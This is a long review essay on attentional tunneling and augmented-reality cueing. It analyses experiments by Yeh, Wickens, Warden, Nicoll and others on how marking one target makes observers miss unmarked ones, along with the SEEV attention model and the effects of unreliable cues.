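In *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*, Iani and Wickens (2004) had 40 pilots fly three approaches in a simulator with such a display. Half followed a tunnel, and the other half followed written heading and altitude commands. A small map in the corner showed the route and the weather. On the last approach, a weather system on the map changed direction shortly before the pilots had to choose between a short route and a detour. Half the pilots in each group also heard a radio warning of a thunderstorm.

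After the flight, 60 percent of the pilots who used the tunnel said they had noticed the change, compared with 20 percent of the others. Among pilots who heard no warning, 4 of 10 with the tunnel and none of 10 without it said so. If the tunnel had held their attention, the pilots using it should have noticed the change less often. The tunnel also made flying much easier. Pilots using it strayed from the route by an average of 15 meters, compared with 203 meters for the others, so they probably had more attention to spare for the map. However, the detection figures depend on the pilots' memory, and the tunnel made no significant difference to which route they chose.

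Other experiments found that a tunnel did make pilots miss things. Iani and Wickens cite work by Thomas and Wickens in which pilots using a tunnel were worse at noticing very unusual events. They also cite a simulation in which the tunnel led the aircraft into another's path, which pilots could discover only by looking outside. In the published version of their study, Iani and Wickens suggest two reasons for the different results. The pilots in their own study knew that watching the weather was part of the job, and the map was inside the cockpit, on the same display as the tunnel. In a 2009 review, Wickens and Alexander concluded that pilots missed more unexpected events when a compelling three-dimensional display in the cockpit attracted their attention.

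Tunneling therefore doesn't require an overlay. But a pilot looking at the panel may miss an aircraft outside because it is out of view, whereas a pilot using a HUD can miss one directly behind the symbols.

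## How cueing one target can cause another to be missed

A cue can make people miss an object even if the cue's symbols never hold their attention. The cue saves time by letting people find the target without looking at most other objects, but one of those objects may matter more than the target.

### The time a cue saves

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, apply the standard model of one-by-one search, in which the scene holds n objects besides the target, each inspection takes a time T, and checking the target and responding take a time a:

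unaided search time = a + nT/2

search time with a perfect cue = a + T

Warden and colleagues estimate a at 4.6 seconds and T at 0.33 seconds, so a cued search should take 4.93 seconds. An unaided search of 10 seconds leaves 5.4 seconds for inspection, enough for about 16 objects. On average, the observer has inspected half the scene when they find the target, so the scene should hold about 33 objects.

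The group measured these times in a room with 32 objects. The match doesn't confirm the model, because the group seems to have calculated a and T from the same two average times, and two unknowns can nearly always fit two averages. Changing the number of objects would test the model. If it is right, doubling the number to 64 should add about 5.3 seconds to an unaided search and nothing to a cued one.

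In *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2022) analyzed searches by 24 people. Each person sat in the middle of a room with objects built from toy blocks spread across the half circle in front of them. They saw which object to look for, then searched for it while wearing an augmented-reality headset. An arrow pointing to the target cut the average search time from 10.2 to 4.87 seconds and the error rate from 18.8 to 7.3 percent.

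The same people also searched with two other cues. A small map that highlighted the target's position cut the average search to 6.67 seconds. A picture of the target, which showed people what to look for but not where, cut it only to 9.21 seconds. The picture could help people rule out objects of the wrong color or size, but they still had to inspect the rest. The arrow and the map therefore probably saved time mostly because people inspected fewer objects.

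With 32 objects, an unaided observer inspects about 16 of them and a cued observer inspects one. The 15 extra inspections were unnecessary in the block experiment because the room always contained exactly one target. If the room also contained a second target that the cue didn't mark, an unaided observer would have an even chance of finding it before the other one. A cued observer would lose that chance, so the model predicts 50 additional misses in every 100 searches.

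Real observers should do better than that because they don't inspect objects in random order. Warden and colleagues cite psychologist Jeremy Wolfe's guided search model, in which features such as a distinctive color steer attention toward likely targets. A conspicuous second target might therefore attract attention despite the cue.

### The nuclear device

The 1998 Army experiment by Yeh and colleagues included such a target. Of the sixteen participants, eight were civilian graduate students or staff at the University of Illinois and eight were Army personnel. Six of the Army personnel worked with an officer training program, and two belonged to the National Guard. Each participant sat in a room with hilly terrain projected on three walls and wore glasses that added the helmet-display symbols to the view.

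Participants played scouts in unfamiliar country. On each search they looked for a tank, a soldier, a land mine or a nuclear device, without knowing which would be there. When they found an object, they pressed a button, identified it as friend or foe if it was a tank or soldier, and gave its compass bearing. While searching, they also had to watch a bar that grew across the lower left of the display, and press another button within five seconds after it passed a mark.

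The system marked every tank, half of the mines and none of the soldiers. In each block of 20 searches, six contained a single tank, six a single soldier and six a single mine. The other two contained a nuclear device within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The device stood out from the ground more than the other targets did.

Each person completed at least ten blocks and so faced at least 20 devices. The device was rare, but the observers knew what it looked like and that it mattered most, and they had encountered it before, so it didn't surprise them the way the airliner surprised pilots in the runway experiments.

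Participants detected 72 percent of devices near an unmarked soldier and 53 percent near a marked tank, so they missed 28 and 47 per 100. The difference is 19 additional misses per 100, an increase of about two-thirds. A difference this large would arise by chance in about two of every thousand experiments if detection were equally likely in both cases, but its size is uncertain. The published statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about 8 to 30 additional misses per 100.

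Both figures are well below the 50 additional misses the simple model predicts. In both conditions, observers also missed the device less often than the model predicts, presumably because it was conspicuous and the experimenters had placed it where people were likely to look.

Civilians found marked targets faster than Army personnel did, which Yeh and colleagues attribute to the soldiers' training. Soldiers learn to check some kinds of ground first, such as the front of a hill before a valley, but the experimenters had not placed the targets according to those rules. If the soldiers kept to this routine, they might also have been expected to find more devices than the civilians, but the analysis shows no sign that they did. With only eight people in each group, though, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

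Observers reported about 98 percent of the tanks and soldiers that appeared alone, compared with 72 percent of the devices near soldiers. This comparison isn't fair, though Yeh and colleagues attribute the gap to the device's rarity. A search with one target could end correctly only when the observer found that target. A search with a device contained two objects, and reporting the other one counted as missing the device.

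### Tanks, soldiers and mines

The marked companion was always a tank and the unmarked companion was always a soldier, so the experiment changed both the marking and the type of target at once. Yeh and colleagues adjusted the targets' contrast so that tanks and soldiers stood out from the ground about equally, but the two still differed in size and shape. If people find tanks more easily than soldiers even without an arrow, they will more often report the tank before they notice the device.

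Comparing marked and unmarked mines avoids this problem, because the system marked half of the mines and they were otherwise the same. People found marked mines much faster. The analysis in the report's appendix implies an average difference of about 7 seconds. They found nearly all of the mines with or without the cue, with no reliable difference in accuracy.

The cue also replaced the observers' usual order of search. Without it, they found targets on the left wall later than targets on the other two. They began each search facing the center wall and, judging by this pattern, often turned right first and reached the left wall last. With a cue, they found mines about equally fast on every wall. This supports the idea that a cue makes observers skip some inspections, not just do them faster, since someone who turns directly to a mark on the left never searches the right wall.

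The device never appeared near a mine, so the experiment's measure of the harm from cueing is confounded, although its measure of the benefit is not. Putting some devices near marked mines and others near unmarked mines would have removed the confound. The cue is still the most likely cause of much of the difference, because it saved so much time on the mines, but the tank itself may have caused some of the 19 additional misses.

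### Stopping early and failing to notice

Because each search ended with the first report, some of the misses may be due to early stopping, in which the search ends before the observer reaches the second target. When attention narrows, by contrast, the observer looks toward the device during the search but doesn't notice it, because attention is on the arrow or the place it points to.

The remedy for the misses depends on their cause. If they come from early stopping, requiring the operator to keep searching after the first find should recover most of the missed targets. More time may not help if they come from narrowing, since the operator has already looked in the right direction. Early stopping also fits the definition of attentional tunneling poorly, because an observer who reports the tank at once and moves on has ended the search too soon but has not stayed too long with anything.

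A rough calculation shows how much early stopping could explain. Suppose that in each search with a device, the observer reports whichever object they find first. The odds that they found the device first were 72 to 28 (about 2.6 to 1) when it was near a soldier, and 53 to 47 (about 1.1 to 1) when it was near a tank. The simplest model assumes that an observer is equally likely to find a given object in any second of the search. The odds then fall in proportion to how much faster people find the other object. Early stopping alone would produce the whole drop if people found a marked tank about 2.3 times as fast as an unmarked soldier, with no change in how well they noticed the device.

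That is close to the measured effect of cues. The arrow in the block experiment made searches 2.1 times as fast. In the Army experiment, the cue saved about 7 seconds on mines, in searches that Yeh and colleagues describe as lasting 5 to 15 seconds, which implies that it made them roughly 1.9 to 2.4 times as fast. But the mines were the smallest targets, so a cue may have helped more with them than with the tanks. If people found marked tanks only 1.5 times as fast as unmarked soldiers, early stopping would have lowered detection of the device from 72 to 63 percent, and something else would have to explain the remaining 10 points.

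The detection times also fit early stopping. When people reported a device near a marked tank, they did so sooner than for devices near soldiers, and slightly sooner than for marked tanks on other searches. So they tended to find these devices quickly or not at all, as expected if the slower finds are missing because people had already reported the tank. Yeh and colleagues offer another explanation, that the arrow turned people toward the part of the scene containing the device, and its unusual size and shape then helped them see it.

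The position of the devices suggests attentional narrowing. The experimenters put each device where the observer's view would probably pass over it on the way to its companion target. For instance, if a tank stood in the middle of the left wall, they put the device to its right, so that an observer turning left from the center would pass the device first. If this worked as intended, many people who missed a device had already turned past it before they stopped searching.

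But a person who turns quickly toward a mark may notice little along the way. The unaided searches show that this evidence is weak. Even with no arrow drawing observers elsewhere, a target on the center wall, which they faced at the start, often entered their view more than once before they noticed it. Head tracking alone can't show whether they looked directly at a device and missed it.

General overload is a less likely explanation than either early stopping or narrowing. A cue makes the search easier, so it should leave people more spare attention. Participants also did equally well on the growing-bar task with and without cueing, although Yeh and colleagues suspect the task was too easy to reveal a difference.

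They suggest that the cue raised people's expectations about where the target would be, which kept them from examining the surroundings for something more important. They think the cue guided the search more strongly than the priority given in the instructions. This fits the result well, but observers with that expectation might either stop searching early or fail to notice the device on the way to the target. Early stopping is probably the larger part, since little else is needed to account for the numbers. An experiment in which observers had to keep reporting objects until they judged the scene to be clear would give a firmer answer, because stopping after the first report could not explain any devices they still missed.

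### Helmet-mounted and hand-held displays

The researchers later published two experiments in a journal article, *Target cuing in visual search* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1999). The first is almost certainly the one in the 1998 report, because both compare world-referenced with screen-referenced symbols and have the same main result. At the end of the 1998 report, the researchers also announce a comparison of helmet-mounted and hand-held displays, which is the article's second experiment. Anyone who cites the report and the article as separate evidence is therefore probably counting the same 16 people twice.

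In the second experiment, observers again searched terrain for hidden targets, with cues shown on either a world-referenced helmet display or a hand-held one. The cues again helped them find the expected targets but drew their attention away from the unexpected one. This distraction was smaller with the hand-held display.

The search-time model predicts this. A person with a hand-held display has to look down to read the cue, then look up and work out which part of the scene it refers to. They do more of the searching themselves, so they have more chances to come across something else, but they should also take longer to find the marked target. Warden and colleagues, reviewing this experiment and later ones by the same group, report that cues on a helmet display helped people more than similar cues on a display lower down.

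But a hand-held display differs from a helmet display in other ways. Its symbols don't overlay the scene, so they can't hide an object or hold the attention of someone who is looking up. The user also has to look away from the cue, which may prompt a fresh look at the surroundings, just as looking down at a panel may remind a pilot to look up. The experiment changed all of these together, so it can't show which one reduced the misses.

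Researchers have not settled on one explanation either. *Visual Search in Augmented Reality* attributes the missed targets in this line of research to overlay clutter, while *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* cites the same 1999 article as evidence of attentional tunneling. Warden and Wickens are authors of both papers, and Wickens is also an author of the 1999 article. Clutter seems unlikely to be the main cause in the 1998 experiment, because most of the symbols, including the heading scale and the growing bar, were on the display in every search. Only the arrow and the reticle were specific to marked targets, and in the world-referenced version the reticle surrounded the tank, not the device.

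Observers with world-referenced helmet symbols reported the device 17 percent more often than those with the screen-referenced reticle, which is harder to reconcile with the model. Observers with the reticle still had to look around for the tank, so they should have found more devices. Yeh and colleagues suggest that symbols that move with the scene direct attention outward, as scene-linked symbols seem to do for pilots. The advantage also appeared near soldiers, where there was no arrow or reticle, so more precise cueing can't explain it.

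The evidence for this advantage is thin. Only eight people used each kind of display, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.05), and only for devices near soldiers. The world-referenced symbols also made people somewhat worse at telling friend from foe.

The evidence that cueing itself causes harm is stronger, since the harm appeared in both experiments, but both came from the same research group. In both, observers searched for rare targets that the system never marked. The 1998 experiment also used perfectly reliable cues, and people may search more widely when they know that cues can be wrong.

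### Boxes and eye movements

Eye tracking can show what the head tracking in the Army experiment could not. In the conference poster *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing*, Hulleman, Li and Wolfe (2025) used it to study how a box around an object affects the person looking at the screen. The box might guide the eye to an object the person would otherwise pass over. It might also make the object easier to recognize once the person looks at it, for example by separating it from the background.

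Twenty people searched for a letter T among Ls on a mottled gray background. Each display had 24 letters, and half of the displays contained a T. On some displays, the researchers drew a yellow box around every letter, which showed where the letters were but not which one was the T. Some letters stood out more than others. On a gray scale from 0 to 255, the faintest Ts differed from their surroundings by 15 steps and the clearest by 105.

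People saw every display twice. In the first experiment, they saw it once with boxes and once without, in either order. In the second, they saw every display first without boxes, then saw half of the displays again with boxes and the other half again without. Repeating some displays without boxes made it possible to separate the effect of the boxes from any improvement due to seeing a display a second time.

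In both experiments, people missed fewer of the faintest Ts when the letters had boxes, and they took no longer to respond. Boxes did not reduce misses of the clearer Ts, and in the second experiment they slowed responses to those Ts. When the display contained no T, the boxes did not affect errors or response times.

The eye movements explain the improvement. Hulleman and colleagues divided the misses into search errors, in which the person never looked directly at the T, and recognition errors, in which the person looked at it and moved on. In this task, the boxes reduced search errors by getting people to look at the faint Ts more often, but they did not measurably help people recognize a T once they were looking at it.

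Boxes may therefore leave the hardest part of the judgment as hard as before, because a person whose eye is drawn to a dim shape still has to decide what it is. The same measurements would also help explain the missed nuclear devices by showing whether most of the misses were search errors, in which observers stopped too soon or skipped over the device, or recognition errors, in which they looked straight at it without noticing it (inattentional blindness).

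The experiments don't directly test what happens to a target without a box, because on each display either every letter had a box or none did. Still, the results give some reason to expect that people would miss such a target more often. With boxes, people looked at more of the faint Ts without taking longer, so the additional looks probably replaced looks at something else, perhaps empty background. This did no harm on these displays, because the background held no targets. But if software puts boxes around some objects and fails to detect another, the undetected object is part of what looks like background, and people may look there less often than they would without any boxes.

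## What makes the effect larger, smaller or absent

To test whether marking one target makes people miss a more important, unmarked one, an experimenter has to compare misses in searches with and without the cue. Warden did this in three experiments and found no reliable increase in misses. A doctoral student at Flinders University in Australia also ran three experiments and found an increase in some versions but not others.

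### Warden's three experiments

Before each search, participants saw a picture of a routine target, such as a rock, a log or a bottle. They then had to find it among other objects in a natural scene. In one search out of six, the scene also contained an improvised explosive device, such as a pipe bomb. Warden told participants that the system never marked these devices and that finding one was a higher priority than finding the routine target. Participants could select up to two objects and ended each search by pressing a key.

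In the first experiment, participants searched photographs that each contained 12, 24 or 37 objects on a very wide desktop monitor. In the second, they wore an augmented-reality headset that showed a scene 157 degrees wide. Its display covered only 43 degrees at a time, so they had to turn their heads to see the rest. In the third, they moved at walking pace along a dirt path in virtual reality, with 22 objects beside it. The cues included arrows, outlines, small maps and a line drawn from the center of the display to the target, and some searches had two cues at once.

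Cues made searches for the routine target faster and more accurate. On the desktop, they cut the average search time from 5.01 to 3.18 seconds and the error rate from 13 to 5 percent. With the headset, search time fell from 8.63 to 4.53 seconds and the error rate from 25 to 7 percent. In virtual reality, search time fell from 13.21 to 8.98 seconds and the error rate from 45 to 15 percent.

Participants missed many of the explosive devices whether or not the system cued the routine target. On the desktop, they missed 48 percent with the cue and 43 percent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. With the headset, they missed about 65 percent overall, and cueing again had no significant effect. In virtual reality, they missed about 7 more devices per 100 with the cue, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 3 fewer to 17 more.

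Warden then pooled the results from all 119 people in these analyses. Cueing the routine target raised misses by 4 or 5 per 100, with a confidence interval from 1 fewer to 10 more (t(118) = 1.50, p = .14, Cohen's d = 0.12). Cohen's d expresses the difference relative to the variation between people, and researchers usually call values near 0.2 small. Misses increased, as predicted, in all three experiments.

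More helpful cues did not clearly cause more misses. Two cues made routine searches faster than one, but participants missed about as many devices with two. The line from the center of the display was the most effective single cue on the desktop, and participants using it missed about 11 more devices per 100 than without a cue. That difference was only marginally significant (p = .067) and one of several Warden tested, so it is weak evidence that a more compelling cue does more harm.

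The conference paper *Enhancing Visual Search in Large Naturalistic Environments with Augmented Reality Cueing* (2025) reports new data from a very similar headset experiment. It tested 37 people from the University of Michigan's engineering college, whereas Warden tested psychology students at Colorado State University. Wrong cues pointed to an empty place instead of to the wrong object. Single cues again saved about 4 seconds and reduced errors by about 19 percentage points. The scenes sometimes contained an unmarked explosive device, but the published results cover only the routine target. They therefore add evidence that cues help, but none on whether cues cause people to miss something else.

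### What the null result can rule out

Warden suggests that too few searches included an explosive device to detect attentional tunneling. The shortage was mainly in the searches without a cue. The desktop and headset tests each used 15 kinds of cue, single or combined, and one condition without a cue, with the same number of searches for each. As a result, each person encountered about 30 devices near a marked routine target but only 2 near an unmarked one. The comparison was noisy because a person's miss rate with 2 devices can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent.

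The null result does not rule out a small effect. If the true increase is 4.5 misses per 100, the pooled analysis had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. Equal numbers of cued and uncued searches would have roughly halved the margin of error, and an increase of that size would probably have been significant. These estimates treat each device as an independent chance to miss, which is an approximation.

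Warden's results are harder to reconcile with a large effect. The experiments had about an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase of 8 misses per 100, and would almost certainly have detected an increase of 19 per 100, as in the 1998 Army experiment, where detection fell from 72 to 53 percent. The two estimates differ by about 14 misses per 100, slightly more than their combined margin of error. Chance could still explain this difference, especially since the Army experiment had only 16 participants, but differences between the tasks probably explain some of it.

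### The rare threat in the Flinders experiments

In *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, David Nicoll used a video game that simulated military overwatch, in which a soldier watches an area for threats. Participants had to click on any threat they saw during a demanding task. One kind of threat appeared often and could be cued, while another appeared rarely and was never cued. Nicoll measured inattentional blindness as the share of rare threats that participants missed.

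In Nicoll's first experiment, each participant encountered the rare threat repeatedly, in equal numbers of cued and uncued trials, and every cue marked a real threat. This avoided the imbalance in Warden's design. Participants did better on the marked threats and paid considerably more attention to them. They also tended to miss more of the rare threats, but not clearly enough to confirm Nicoll's prediction. A cue can therefore shift attention noticeably without clearly increasing misses.

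Nicoll then changed the design so that each participant encountered the rare threat only once. Some participants had informative cues on the frequent threats, some had uninformative cues, and some had none. Participants with either kind of cue were more likely to miss the rare threat than those without cues, but the two kinds affected attention differently.

The third experiment repeated the second in virtual reality. The results with informative cues closely matched the earlier ones, but the results with uninformative cues were closer to those with no cue. Nicoll suggests that the effect of irrelevant cues depends on the search context. One of the two results may also have been due to chance, because each person could give only one answer, seen or missed. A design like this requires about 100 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the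 Army experiment. The evidence about informative cues is stronger because the result held on both kinds of display.

The difference in results between Nicoll's first and second experiments suggests that a cue does more harm when the unmarked threat is unexpected. People who have already encountered a rare threat know it may return, so they may keep looking for it despite the cue. But the second experiment also compared separate groups with and without cues, instead of testing the same people in both conditions, so the difference can't be attributed to surprise alone.

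### The SEEV model

In the early 2000s, Wickens and his coworkers developed a model of how pilots, and later drivers, divide their attention. It is called SEEV after its four parts, salience, effort, expectancy and value. In its simple additive form, the chance of attending to an area increases with the score

attention score = sS − efEF + exEX + vV

S is the area's salience, meaning how strongly it stands out. EF is the effort of moving attention there, for example by turning the head. EX is expectancy, meaning how often the person expects something to happen there, and V is the value of noticing it. The lowercase letters are weights for how strongly each part influences the person. Some versions of the model multiply expectancy by value instead of adding them.

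Suppose a scene contains a tank, which is common, and a nuclear device, which is rare but much more important. The scores below use invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 10, with every weight set to 1.

| | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked device | 3 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Tank without a cue | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Tank with a cue | 8 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 14 |

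Without a cue, the device has 10 of the 16 points, or about 63 percent of the attention. A bright mark makes the tank more salient, and an arrow makes it easier to find. These raise the tank's score to 14, so the device's share falls to 10 of 24, or 42 percent. The device now gets less attention than the tank, although it is no less visible or important than before.

An ideal observer would ignore salience and effort and divide attention according to expectancy multiplied by value. That product is 10 for the device and 6 for the tank, so the device should get more attention with or without the cue. An observer who gives the tank more attention is therefore tunneling. If an accurate cue also raises the observer's expectancy of finding a target at the cued location, the tank gets an even larger share of attention, but part of that increase is justified.

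The model also provides a possible explanation for a small or absent effect. If instructions raise the weight on value from 1 to 1.5, the device scores 15 and the marked tank 14.5, so the device again gets slightly more attention. More frequent devices would shift attention in a similar way by raising expectancy. However, the model could fit almost any result if researchers chose the weights freely for each experiment. To test it, they would have to estimate the weights from one set of searches and use them to predict the results of another.

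SEEV predicts where attention goes, but not what a person notices. Oren Griffiths, who supervised Nicoll's thesis, says in iTnews' *Defence paints up 'looked but didn't see' errors for augmented reality combatants*, an article about research sponsored by the Australian Army, that people who miss a target because of an augmented-reality cue are often as likely to look at it as those who notice it. If so, eye movements alone can't explain those misses. In Hulleman and colleagues' letter search, by contrast, boxes reduced misses by getting people to look at more of the faint targets.

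### Why the experiments disagree

The table compares the Army experiment with Warden's. The last row gives the additional misses on the high-priority target when the other target had a cue.

| | Army experiment (1998) | Warden (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 16 | 119 in three experiments |
| Searches with a high-priority target | 1 in 10 | 1 in 6 |
| Salience of that target | Stood out more than other targets | Reduced contrast in the first two experiments |
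| Typical search time | 5 to 15 seconds | Averages of 3 to 13 seconds |
| End of the search | First report | Participant's key press, after up to two selections |
| Reliability of cues | Always right | Always right in half the session, 83 percent right in the other half |
| Additional misses per 100 | 19 | 4 or 5 |

The rule for ending the search is the most likely reason the effect was much smaller in Warden's experiment than in the Army experiment. In the Army experiment, early stopping alone could account for most or all of the additional misses. Warden's participants could keep looking after they selected the routine target, which should make the effect much smaller if early stopping caused most of the Army effect.

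But Warden's participants could also choose to stop searching early. On the desktop, even without a cue, they missed 43 percent of the explosive devices but made errors on only 15 percent of routine targets. Some may have pressed the key after finding the routine target, without checking for a device. They may have done this about equally often with and without a cue, which would raise the overall miss rate without making cues look harmful.

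Rarity could explain part of that overall rate. Warden cites a 2007 finding by Wolfe and colleagues that people persistently miss targets that seldom appear. But rarity is a poor explanation for the difference between Warden's results and the Army's, because one search in ten is not much rarer than one in six. If expectancy in the example above rises in proportion to target frequency, from 1 to about 1.7, the device's share of attention with a cue rises only from 42 to 43 percent.

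How often a threat appears could matter more in the Flinders experiments, where participants in the later versions encountered the rare threat only once. But a large effect doesn't require surprise, because each participant in the Army experiment encountered at least 20 nuclear devices. The experiments may have measured two different problems. Early stopping would explain the Army result, and not expecting the threat would explain why Nicoll found a clearer effect when it appeared only once.

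Differences in salience don't explain the results as well. SEEV predicts that a cue will draw less attention away from a conspicuous object, yet the effect was larger in the Army experiment, where the device stood out. Warden had reduced the contrast of the objects in the first two experiments so that none would attract the eye. That probably made the explosive devices harder to find in every condition, which left fewer detections for a cue to prevent. But people on the desktop missed 43 percent of devices without a cue, so the miss rate could still have risen considerably.

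Time pressure is a more plausible influence. Warden asked participants to be fast and accurate but let them decide when to finish, so they could use the time a cue saved to look for explosive devices. The desktop results give some sign that they did. Each additional object in the scene added about 0.09 seconds to a search without a cue and about 0.03 seconds to a search with one. If people had gone straight to a perfect cue and stopped, additional objects should have added no time. Warden suggests that they may have been checking for explosive devices, although the average also includes cues that were wrong or gave only a rough location. The demanding task in Nicoll's game probably left less time for such checking.

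Unreliable cues may also have encouraged Warden's participants to look around, whereas the Army's cues were always right. Warden combined searches from the reliable and unreliable parts of the session, and asked participants in both to check each marked object against the picture they had seen.

One experiment could test early stopping and expectancy together. Observers would search scenes for a common target and a rarer, more important one, and the system would mark the common target in half of the searches. In some sessions the search would end with the first report, and in others observers would have to keep reporting targets until they judged the scene clear. If early stopping causes the harm, cueing should increase misses only when the first report ends the search. If cueing also increases misses when observers have to keep searching, their attention has probably narrowed.

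A separate group would encounter the important target much less often. If low expectancy makes people more vulnerable to a cue, the cue should increase misses more in this group. The experimenters could surprise each person more than once, because Hirschhorn, Biderman and colleagues (2024) report in *Using virtual reality to induce multi-trial inattentional blindness* that people can fail to notice objects over many trials, even when the experimenters measure their awareness after each one.

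To detect an increase of 5 misses per 100, a study would need about 100 people for each stopping rule. Each person would need 16 important targets in cued searches and 16 in uncued ones. If one search in six had an important target, each person would do 192 searches, as many as in Warden's one-hour desktop session. If only one in fifty did, each person would do 1,600 searches, which would take more than eight hours at the same pace.

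## What happens when cues are sometimes wrong

Every cue in the 1998 Army experiment pointed to a real target, but detection software makes mistakes. It may mark a farm truck as a tank, and the observer may report a tank without checking. It may also fail to mark a tank under trees, and the observer may pass over the trees because the display has no mark there. In both cases the observer relies too much on software that is wrong. Tunneling can occur even when the mark is right, as when an observer studies a correctly marked tank and misses a soldier with a missile launcher beside it.

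An observer might miss that soldier because the lack of a mark made them relax, or because the mark on the tank held their attention. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to compare scenes where the system marks nothing with scenes where it marks something near the soldier. Relaxing should cause misses in both, so extra misses near a marked object suggest tunneling.

Unreliable cues might even reduce tunneling, because an observer who doubts a cue has a reason to look elsewhere.

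### Less reliable cues on a simulated unmanned aircraft

Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens tested the effect of unreliable cues in *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001). Sixteen military personnel searched for camouflaged targets from a simulated unmanned aircraft. The system cued some of the targets, and the cues were either always right or right 75 percent of the time. The terrain appeared at two levels of realism. An earlier report of what is evidently the same experiment, *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000), adds that half of the participants steered and the other half watched routes that the first half had flown.

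Cues helped people find the targets they expected but drew attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller when the cues were less reliable. In particular, people found more of the unexpected targets beside a cued object when the cues were 75 percent reliable. This supports the idea that people search more widely when they doubt the cues, but they may also have examined each marked object more carefully and noticed the target beside it.

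If engineers make cues more accurate without reducing the number of targets the software fails to mark, observers may miss more of those targets than before. Making cues less reliable is not a sensible remedy, since it removes some of their benefit and adds false targets.

The effect of realism is harder to interpret. In the 2001 article, more realistic terrain made people rely more on reliable cues. But according to the earlier account, realism did not directly change how much people trusted the display. In the doctoral dissertation *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) attributes the effects of realism to targets being harder to see in the more detailed scenes. These findings are compatible, because a person can rely on a cue more when the search gets harder without trusting it more. Yeh also found that steering took up attention, which affected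 people's performance with unreliable cues.

With 16 people, the experiment could not measure any of these effects precisely. The conference paper, dissertation and article appear to describe the same experiment, so their agreement adds no independent support.

Accounts of the experiment differ on how reliable the cues were. The original article gives 75 percent, but Warden and colleagues later gave 85 percent and said that soldiers received the cues on either a helmet display or a hand-held one. That comparison of displays matches a different experiment, which Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003) reported in *Head Up versus Head Down*, so Warden and colleagues may have combined the two.

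### Following an arrow to the wrong object

In their 2023 experiment, Warden and colleagues measured how often people accept a wrong cue. The set-up was much like their earlier toy-block experiment, but with 56 psychology students and 48 objects. The students studied a picture of the target for five seconds before each search, then searched without help or with the same arrow, map or picture cues as before.

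For half of the students, the cues were always right. For the other half, the target was missing from the room in 2 of the 12 searches with each cue, and the arrow and the map pointed to a look-alike that differed from it in two features, such as a color and a shape. To answer correctly, students had to select a plain blue block that meant "not present" instead of the look-alike. The experimenters had warned them that the cues might be wrong.

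The arrow saved about 10 seconds compared with searching unaided. The map took 2 or 3 seconds longer than the arrow. The picture made people slower than they were with no cue, probably because they compared it carefully with one object after another. All three cues improved accuracy, which was 65 percent without a cue.

| | Arrow | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the cue was right | 89% | 80% |
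| Correct answers when the cue was wrong | 13% | 43% |
| Average time for a wrong answer to a wrong cue | 11.3 seconds | 37.6 seconds |
| Average time for a correct answer to a wrong cue | 41.0 seconds | 52.1 seconds |

When the arrow was wrong, students' wrong answers took about as long as searches with correct cues. Warden and colleagues conclude that people had mostly followed the arrow without checking. Across the three cues, students gave the right answer in only 23 percent of searches with a wrong cue. (One sentence in the article gives 57 percent instead of 43 for the picture cue, but only 43 fits the overall figure.) Warden and colleagues also cite work by Mifsud's group, in which people using a directional cue often failed to notice that it was wrong.

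The comparison between the arrow and the picture is somewhat uneven because a wrong arrow pointed to the wrong object, while a "wrong" picture still showed the correct target, which was simply missing from the room. Since the picture never led anyone to the look-alike, it is unsurprising that people using it made fewer errors.

The map is a better comparison for the arrow, because it also pointed to the look-alike. The map saved less time than the arrow, but people followed it to the wrong object about as often. So this experiment shows a large difference between cues that indicate where to look and a cue that describes what to look for, but it doesn't show that each improvement in a cue makes people check it less.

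Students also made some errors because they mistook a look-alike for the target. The objects closely resembled each other, and students with the arrow or the map had to compare the look-alike with a target they had last seen several seconds earlier. Even without a cue, students answered wrongly in about a third of searches. Warden and colleagues estimate that such mistakes could account for about half of the errors with the picture, but a much smaller share of those with the arrow or the map.

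Rejecting a wrong arrow also took 30 seconds longer than accepting one, perhaps because students who noticed a mismatch searched the rest of the room before concluding that the target was absent. This delay gives a person under time pressure a reason to accept a doubtful object, even if they don't trust the cue much. A "reject" button that didn't require searching the whole scene might reduce these errors, though the experiment didn't include one.

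### Marked houses and unmarked tanks

Warden's group tested a single level of imperfect reliability. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) tested six levels, from 25 to 100 percent, to find out how reliable marks must be before they help. The group included a scientist from the US Army's night-vision laboratory, which funded part of the work, but the participants were 83 students and 57 online workers rather than soldiers.

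Participants looked at still pictures of grassland and clicked on every tank they could find, with no time limit. The system marked objects by showing a small picture of a tank above them. For some participants, it left some tanks unmarked but never marked anything else. For the others, it marked every tank but also some houses. Everyone also searched nine scenes with no marks as a baseline.

False marks did far more harm than missing ones. Even a fairly small share of marked houses made people miss more tanks than they did without help, although every tank they missed was marked. People also clicked on more houses. Those who had false marks were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as those who had missing marks, and twice as likely to click on something that wasn't a tank. Missing marks never made people worse at finding tanks than they were without help, even when the system marked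 only a quarter of the tanks.

Monfort and colleagues suggest that people gave up when false marks filled the scene. As the number of marked houses grew, people spent less time on each picture and reported less mental fatigue than those who faced unmarked tanks. But the number of tanks may also explain part of this. At each level of reliability, a participant saw 36 objects that were either tanks or marked houses. At 25 percent reliability, the group with missing marks had 36 tanks to find, while the group with false marks had 9 among 27 marked houses. The group with false marks may have finished sooner because they had fewer tanks to click on. People also tend to miss targets more often when they are rare. At 85 percent, the groups had 36 and 30 tanks respectively, so this explanation can account for little of the harm that a small share of false marks caused.

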